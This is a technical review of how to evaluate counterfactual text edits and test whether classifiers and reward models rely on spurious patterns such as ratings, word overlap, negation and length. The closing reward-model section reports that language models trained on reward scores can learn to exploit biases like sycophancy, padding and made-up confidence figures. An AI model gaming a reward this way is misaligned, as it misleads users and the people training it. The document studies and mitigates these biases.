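| Editor | Target flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency, general readers | Fluency, bank staff | Plausibility, bank staff |
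|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst fluency ratings. Its perplexity may have benefited from being scored by a larger version of GPT-2, the model it writes with, but two other scoring models gave similar results. A more direct reason for the low ratings is that PPLM often stopped mid-sentence when it reached its length limit. This hardly affects perplexity, because each word before the cutoff may be quite predictable.

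Across all the sentences, the correlation between perplexity and the general readers' fluency ratings was −0.06, which is practically zero. The correlation between edit distance and those ratings was −0.21, but it disappeared when Dobiczek looked at each editor separately. In this study, edit distance helped rank the editors but didn't help identify a given editor's more fluent sentences.

Bank staff and general readers gave similar fluency ratings to the same sentences, so only plausibility needs specialist raters. RELITC replaced "expansion in economic activity" with "impact of the response" in a statement about what was "still robust". The result is grammatical, but the bank staff couldn't tell what it meant. All three editors averaged below the scale's midpoint of 3 for plausibility, even though RELITC reached the target label 74% of the time. These averages come from only 15 sentences,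 so the ranking by plausibility is uncertain.

In a smaller study of iFlip by Wang and colleagues, three people rated edits of 10 news articles from 1 to 6 on completeness (whether the edit sufficiently explains the decision), overall satisfaction and feasibility. iFlip with written feedback averaged between 4.8 and 5.1 on the three questions, and neither of the two single-prompt methods exceeded 3.4. The raters mostly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.65 for completeness and 0.87 for the other two questions.

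None of these questions is about minimality, so the questionnaire didn't penalise iFlip for straying further from the original news articles than either rival, as it did with two of the three editors in the main test. Some of iFlip's lead may also reflect its higher flip rate, because a text that fails to flip the label can't show how to reach a different outcome. With 10 articles, one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the averages.

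### Ratings by language models

Wang and colleagues also had three language models answer the same questions. The models also rated iFlip highest, and their agreement with the human raters was 0.72, but they were less reliable on smaller differences. They rated CGG, which names important words in the prompt, slightly above plain prompting with FIZLE on all three questions, while people preferred FIZLE on all three. On feasibility, the models' agreement with each other was only 0.40.

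Scores from different models can't be combined. Mistral-7B gave MiCE's film reviews an average grammar score of 4.35 in CEval, while GPT-3.5 gave MiCE 2.71 in the 2025 study on the same benchmark. Models may also be biased towards their own writing. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that GPT-4 preferred its own texts when it judged counterfactuals. They suspect that safety training caused this preference, since GPT-4's texts contained no harmful content.

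The target label can also affect the score. To check Mistral's ratings, Nguyen and colleagues compared SNLI pairs with different labels, assuming that an entailment is more cohesive than a contradiction. Llama 2's pairs scored 4.29 for cohesiveness when the label was entailment and 2.01 when it was contradiction. This supports the ratings, but it also means that a good edit towards contradiction gets a low score because its two sentences contradict each other. Cohesiveness scores are therefore comparable between editors only if the editors had the same target labels.

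### Testing what people learn

A more demanding test is whether a person who has seen an explanation can predict the classifier's labels for new texts. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it in two phases, for models that answer questions. A predictor P sees an input x, the model's output y and a changed input z, and guesses the output for z. P then guesses again with an explanation e:

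first guess = P(x, y, z)

second guess = P(x, y, e, z)

The benefit of the explanation is the accuracy of the second guesses minus the accuracy of the first. For example, someone who knows only that "A dull film 3/10" is negative can't tell how the invented classifier will label "A fine film 3/10". After seeing that "A dull film 8/10" is positive, they might correctly guess "negative", because the rating seems to matter more than the adjective.

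*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports a test of this kind with more than 2,100 user responses. On text, no type of explanation clearly improved users' predictions for both existing and changed inputs. Prototype explanations, which compare an input with similar examples, helped users predict the outputs for changed inputs. Users' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help, which is a reason to doubt satisfaction scores like those for iFlip.

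Most of the evidence on counterfactuals comes from tabular data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews several user studies. In one, people who had seen counterfactuals predicted an app's outputs better than people who had seen causal explanations or no explanation, but they also followed the app's advice when it was wrong. In another, counterfactuals did no better than other explanations. Wang and colleagues note that user studies of counterfactuals are uncommon in research on text, and they leave a test of prediction to future work.

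The 2021 study *Explain, Edit, and Understand* let participants edit documents and see how the prediction changed, a design that would suit text classifiers. To test an editor, one could show its counterfactuals to half of the participants during practice, then ask all of them to predict the classifier's labels for unseen texts.

Language models can stand in for the participants, but the result may depend on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested written explanations that language models gave for their own unusual behaviour. Five models predicted that behaviour with and without the explanations. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactual claims that were often wrong. A claim that a certain edit will flip a classifier's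 label is easy to test before reporting it.

### Whether a counterfactual should be fluent

Many researchers treat fluency as a requirement. The main reason, given in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, is that the generated texts should resemble those the classifier will receive in use. McAleese and Keane likewise want changes that stay within the range of inputs the classifier was trained on. Otherwise, a flipped label may not show how the classifier handles ordinary texts.

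One argument against tidying a text is that it can remove evidence of what the classifier has learned. In an example from CEval, a reviewer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash" and is "still screwed up from it" 17 years later. MiCE changed "terrible" to "pretty" and "trash" to "genius" but left the last complaint alone, whereas Llama 2 and the human editors reworded it. The classifier labelled MiCE's version positive with 99.92% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues count the leftover complaint against MiCE because it makes the text less cohesive. For someone studying the classifier, though, it is the most informative part of the edit because it shows that this complaint wasn't enough to keep the label negative.

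Automatic rewriting can also simplify a text unintentionally. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) converted biographies into numerical encodings and back into text without deliberately changing them. The reconstructed biographies had lower perplexity than the originals, apparently because the process had simplified them. If a classifier relied on a detail lost in this process, an editor that worked this way could flip the label without revealing why.

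The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of oddness. A non-word that flips a label is outside the range of normal text, and the objection to it is sound unless people might type such strings on purpose, as spammers do. A review that criticises a film but ends with "8/10" is made of ordinary parts and is odd only because they disagree, and real reviewers sometimes write such things. Perplexity can't distinguish these cases, and a cohesiveness score directly penalises the second.

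Fluency is therefore more useful as a filter than as something to maximise. One could discard edits that are harder to predict than 95% of real texts of similar length, then rank the rest by size alone. Some of the discarded edits are also worth reading, in case the same odd word keeps appearing in them.

### A scoring sheet

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Flips | Target-label flips as a share of all texts that didn't already have the target label, with flips to other labels listed separately |
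| Probability | Probability of the target label before and after the edit |
| Size | Words changed divided by original length, with the unit stated |
| Failures | Their number, and a comparison of editors on the texts that all of them flipped |
| Fluency | Perplexity of the edited and original texts, with the scoring model named |
| Diversity | Average distance between counterfactuals of the same text, if there are several |
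| True label | Labels from at least two people who can't see the classifier's prediction |
| Usefulness | Accuracy of people's predictions on new texts, with and without the counterfactuals |

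## Testing whether the classifier relies on what the edits suggest

Even a counterfactual that scores well on every criterion concerns only one text. To claim that a classifier relies on ratings in general, a researcher also needs to count what many edits have in common, define the suspected feature precisely enough for a program to find it, and change only that feature in texts that were not used in the search.

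### Counting what the edits share

Ross and colleagues did the counting for their IMDB classifier after reading some of MiCE's edits and noticing how often a rating changed. They kept the 902 edits, out of 5,000, that changed at most 5% of a review, or about 11 words in a review of 230. For each word they calculated two ratios:

removal ratio = (word's share of all removals) / (word's share of all words in the reviews)

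insertion ratio = (word's share of all insertions) / (word's share of all words in the reviews)

Suppose the reviews contain a million words and the edits remove 4,000 of them. If "4/10" occurs 50 times and the edits remove it 20 times, it makes up 0.5% of the removals and 0.005% of the text, so its ratio is 100. If "the" occurs 50,000 times and the edits remove it 120 times, its ratio is only 0.6, even though the edits remove more instances of it.

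The table lists the five words with the highest ratios for each target label.

| Target label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty entries are numbers. Most of the others are words that a careful reader would also take as reasons for the label. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may base its prediction on the score alone.

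The counts support a weaker claim: changing the rating is often a way to flip the label with a small edit. A review is among the 902 only if a tiny edit was enough, so reviews in which the rating had little influence on the label are probably underrepresented. MiCE also keeps every replacement in a successful edit, including unnecessary ones. A ratio can also be high by chance. In the example above, a word that occurs ten times and disappears twice has a ratio of 50. Ross and colleagues left out words with fewer than ten occurrences, but that cutoff would keep this word, and they don't report how many edits each ratio is based on.

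### Defining the feature for a program

Testing the suspicion requires deciding what counts as a rating. A program could look for a whole number from 1 to 10 followed by "/10". This would find "4/10" but miss "four out of ten" and "two stars", and it would wrongly count the date "9/10". Reading 50 matches and 50 reviews without a match gives a rough estimate of how often each kind of error occurs.

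One way to define the change is to replace each rating r with 11 − r, which turns "7/10" into "4/10" and "3/10" into "8/10" and leaves the rest of the review the same. A second version of each review could omit the rating, to show how the classifier labels the review without it. For comparison, a third version could change some other number, such as the film's running time.

The test should use every fresh review that contains a rating, including those that MiCE failed to flip with a small edit. Adding "8/10" to negative reviews without a rating would test the other direction. Ross and colleagues didn't run such a test, although it needs no editor and only a few classifier runs per review.

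### A paired test

The test uses the probability change from CEval, measured here as the shift in the probability of the label that the feature seems to favour. Suppose a classifier gives four positive reviews probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60 for "positive", and removing the suspected feature changes these to 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50. The shifts are −0.25, −0.05, −0.30 and −0.10, with a mean of −0.175. None of the new probabilities is below 0.5, so counting label flips would show little or no effect.

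A paired t-test compares the mean shift with how much the shifts vary:

t = mean shift / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of texts. In the example s is 0.119, so t = −0.175 / (0.119 / 2) = −2.94. With four pairs, t must be beyond ±3.18 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, so this result is not significant. Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. If the same four shifts each occurred twice in eight texts, t would be −4.49, which is beyond the limit of ±2.36 for eight pairs.

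The test assumes that the texts are independent, so several edits of the same review shouldn't count as separate texts. With hundreds of texts, even a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so it helps to decide before running the test how large a shift must be to matter.

### From 625 patterns to ten

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of study in UNMASK. They used a language model to find candidate patterns in the training data, but their procedure could also test patterns found by counting edits.

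The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI in 125 batches of 40, without the labels. For each batch, it proposed up to five surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. This produced 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote code that didn't. After the researchers removed faulty and duplicate patterns, 172 remained.

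The next stage looks for patterns that go with a label in the data. It measures this by the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the pattern in texts with the label divided by the odds of finding it in other texts. For negation words in the hypothesis, the published shares correspond to roughly these counts in a set of 1,500 pairs:

| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 158 | 139 |
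| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

The odds are 158/342 = 0.46 for contradictions and 139/861 = 0.16 for the rest, so the odds ratio is 2.86. The paper's introduction gives this figure for the word "never", but the tables give it for a pattern that matches any of 21 negation words, including "never".

The 172 patterns and three labels give 516 such tables. If no pattern had anything to do with any label, about 26 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce these false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth of m with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. Every result up to the last p-value within its limit counts as significant. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results are significant, but the fourth is not,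 because 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04 even though it is below 0.05.

A pattern had to pass this test on 70% of the data and be significant again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. Ravuru and Srivastava dropped patterns that occur in more than 90% of a label's texts and patterns that predict their label less than 35% of the time. They ranked the rest by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

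They ran the trained classifiers only at this point. They first checked pairs where a pattern points to the wrong label, such as neutral pairs with "never" in the hypothesis, to see whether the classifier chose that wrong label unusually often. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns, so the check excluded none of them.

### Removing the pattern and keeping the meaning

In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the true label the same. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being told the intended label. If its label differs from the intended one, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to three times. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as verified if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the paired test gives a p-value below 0.01.

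They trained each classifier three times from different random seeds and reached the same verdicts each time. The shifts in the table are averages over the three runs and appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift, points | Texts | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over 50% of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
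| Over 40% overlap, another measure | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times premise length | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
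| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The strength of a pattern in the data does not reliably predict its effect on the classifier. The negation words have the lowest odds ratio in the table, yet both classifiers respond to them.

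It is unclear whether BERT relies on the last pattern. The pattern's average shift of −7.4 points is larger than those of two patterns that passed, but it failed because only 27 texts were available, which gave a p-value of 0.11 on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, yet they still conclude that BERT does not rely on the pattern. Their 34% corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold they used, the chance was only about 15%.

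For RoBERTa, the pattern with "no" or "none" after "there" or "is" gives a much clearer null result, with a t of −0.11 over 78 texts. For BERT, t was −3.13. Both classifiers received the same edits, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

### Why sentiment words did not pass

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on SST-2 and IMDB with a BERT classifier. The procedure again selected ten patterns for each dataset, all of them sentiment words, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred in enough texts for the paired test, and none passed. The average shifts were −0.3 percentage points for SST-2 and −0.7 for IMDB.

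They had expected this, because words such as "excellent" are real reasons for a positive label. But they go too far in concluding that the classifier has learned to ignore these correlations. The editor had to keep the review positive, so it would normally replace "excellent" with other praise or leave enough praise elsewhere. The small shift therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular word. It may still depend heavily on praise in general.

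The result also doesn't contradict the finding about ratings. None of the ten IMDB patterns was a rating, so the procedure never tested one.

### When an edit changes more than the pattern

Removing a word pattern from a sentence usually changes something else. In one MultiNLI example, the premise is about temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that Hindu or Buddhist temples there can be pagodas. GPT-4o changed this to a claim that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown" and also deleted two instances of "all" from the premise.

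The code correctly finds that four patterns are gone, because "cannot" isn't in the list of negation words. But the new hypothesis still contains a negation, so if BERT responds to negation in general, this edit would make the effect look too small.

Other side effects make a pattern's effect look too large. When a text contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, and the whole shift counts towards each one. Six of the ten patterns involve words such as "no", "never" and "all", and three measure word overlap. So the nine verified patterns are closer to three findings (about overlap, negation and length) than to nine. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that each shift is an upper limit on what its pattern contributes.

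They tested patterns one at a time only on the dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. With joint removal, all ten patterns passed on both classifiers, with shifts of −24 to −67 points. The shift for frequent use of "you" was about −40 points, but a comment that often addresses its reader may also contain an insult, which the same edit would remove. When the editor removed a single pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed on BERT, and interjections failed (p = 0.068).

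The true label can drift too. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and judged that 45 had strictly kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Suppose one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 0.8 each time. That alone would produce an average shift of −8 points, about the size of the whole effect for negation words. The real drifts were subtler, so they probably explain much less. But the reviewer saw only five edits per pattern, too few to rule out label drift as the explanation for any one pattern. People could check all the edits for the most important pattern and repeat the test without the doubtful ones, which would show whether the effect remains.

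The overlap patterns have a related problem, because the editor has to paraphrase much of a sentence to leave at most two shared words, and a paraphrased entailment may be harder to recognise. The paired test gives almost the same result for both classifiers, with t = −4.84 over 106 texts. But the classifiers differ sharply on HANS, a test set where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it, as "man bites dog" doesn't follow from "dog bites man". When the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT labelled 10% of pairs correctly and RoBERTa 81%. BERT's reliance on overlap is therefore well supported, but much of RoBERTa's shift may come from the paraphrasing.

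### Rewriting twice

One remedy is to compare two rewritten texts instead of a rewritten text and its original. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that score answers. An editor rewrites a text to remove the feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back. Both versions have been through the editor, so changes it makes to any text, such as correcting the spelling, should appear in both.

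Suppose the classifier gives the original a probability of 0.80, the version without the feature 0.55, and the version with the feature restored 0.70. The probability falls by 0.25 from the original to the version without the feature, but that version is only 0.15 lower than the one with the feature restored. Rewriting itself seems to have caused the remaining 0.10 of the drop.

Reber and colleagues found significant differences between the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates for length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness. The correction works only to the extent that both versions have the same side effects. If the editor restores a mild complaint as a furious one, or adds a new error in the second rewrite, the comparison will again be inaccurate.

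A simpler check is to have the editor rewrite some texts while keeping the feature. If the classifier's probabilities for these texts also drop, the rewriting itself has an effect. Where a script can make the change, as with ratings, there is little need to correct for this effect.

### Using a second editor and a second classifier

An editor's habits can affect both the candidates and the test. A word may be frequent in the edits because the editor tends to write it. To check this for ratings, one could train a second classifier on reviews from which a script has deleted all ratings, then run MiCE on both classifiers with the same editor. If the edits for the second classifier change ratings just as often, the removal ratio mostly reflects the editor's habits.

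The most direct check on the test is to repeat the edits with a different language model. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but only for finding patterns. It proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten patterns, and its own final ten also covered overlap, negation and length. This is good evidence that the list doesn't depend much on which model proposes it. But GPT-4o made all the edits behind the measured shifts, so the shifts could change if another model made the edits. Repeating the edits should be cheap, since those for MultiNLI cost $6.89.

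### Retraining as further evidence

If a classifier relies on a pattern, training it to depend less on that pattern should improve its accuracy on examples where the pattern suggests the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways of doing this. The most successful one for MultiNLI trains a small model to predict the label from the patterns alone, alongside the main classifier, so that the main classifier gains little from learning the same patterns. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

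For the toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on a balanced sample worked better. The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by the demographic identity mentioned. BERT's accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. Using the ten words with the highest PMI instead of UNMASK's patterns gave 64.8%.

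A smaller shift after retraining isn't enough to show an improvement, because a classifier that responds less to everything also responds less to artifacts. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer for MultiNLI, removing the patterns changed its probabilities 62% less than before. But accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 3.4 points, and robustness didn't improve.

### Reward models

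The same tests apply to reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model gives a score r to an answer y for a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, usually with the formula

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

A single score has no label to flip, so the label comes from comparing two answers and is whichever one the model scores higher. For example, scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73 that the first answer is preferred. A counterfactual is then a changed answer that reverses which of the two scores higher.

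Artifacts matter here because a language model trained on these scores can learn to produce whatever raises them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured such biases in five high-quality reward models (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist despite earlier work on them. They also found biases related to the styles of particular language models and the order of the answers.

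Patterns in preference data alone don't establish such a bias. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's first two stages to RewardBench2, a collection of answers that people had compared. For safety questions, the odds of apologetic wording were 25 times as high in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. In another part of the data, the chosen answers more often named a Hogwarts house from Harry Potter, with an odds ratio of 3.6. These are patterns in people's choices, because Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model, though they write that the procedure recovers known biases of reward models. The Hogwarts pattern is probably an accident of which questions the data contain.

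Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) test reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They start from a list of general attributes of a good answer and use a language model to rewrite an answer, changing one attribute at a time. They call the new answer a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference between two answers, and a semifactual if it doesn't. Collecting the results over many pairs shows which attributes a reward model is most sensitive to overall.

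Jiang and colleagues point out that the method may find no counterfactual for a given pair, and that the rewriting should be more closely linked to the model under study. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found a case where this matters. They looked for bad answers that a reward model scored too high and good answers that it scored too low. Rewriting by attributes found the first kind but failed on the second. Their own method found both kinds by using the reward model's scores to choose each next word from a language model's likely continuations.

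### Adding a behaviour and removing it

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not use a fixed list of attributes. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe in a sentence what made the reward model score one higher, such as a friendly tone or a division into steps. Each description has to pass two tests. A second language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

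The explainer here is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It first learns from descriptions written by GPT-4o, then trains on its own descriptions, learning to prefer those that passed both tests over those that didn't. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions per pair.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
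|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, though more than half of the descriptions still failed at least one of the two tests. The evaluation used a different rewriting model, so the explainer is less likely to have merely learned one model's tendencies, but both rewriting models come from OpenAI and may share some.

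The figures for the fixed list are hard to interpret. They partly measure how well GPT-4o guessed when it chose three attributes for each pair, whereas Jiang and colleagues test attributes by rewriting. If any rise or fall in the score counted as a success, rewrites with random effects would pass both tests about a quarter of the time, more often than the fixed list did. For FsfairX, the list passed only 27% of the tests for adding and 28% of those for removing. If rewriting generally lowered scores, it would hurt one test but help the other, so this can't explain both low rates. Perhaps unsuitable descriptions were counted as failures without any rewriting. Running the same tests with irrelevant behaviours would provide a baseline.

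He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for artifacts. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they found six suspicious preferences, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking uncertainty. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The plain answer is "around 70%", and one rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in this estimate. The confidence figure would be useful if someone had calculated it, but the editor made it up.

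To weaken these preferences, they took pairs that people had judged and added one of the six behaviours to the worse answer. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial features for the original model, the control and the model trained on the edited pairs, in that order.

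| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, training on ordinary data, the control, also produced more than half of each gain. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, adding 4 to 5 points beyond the control. For Skywork, they added less than half a point beyond the control on both tests. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, FsfairX gained 1.7 points over its original score, while RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork 0.4.
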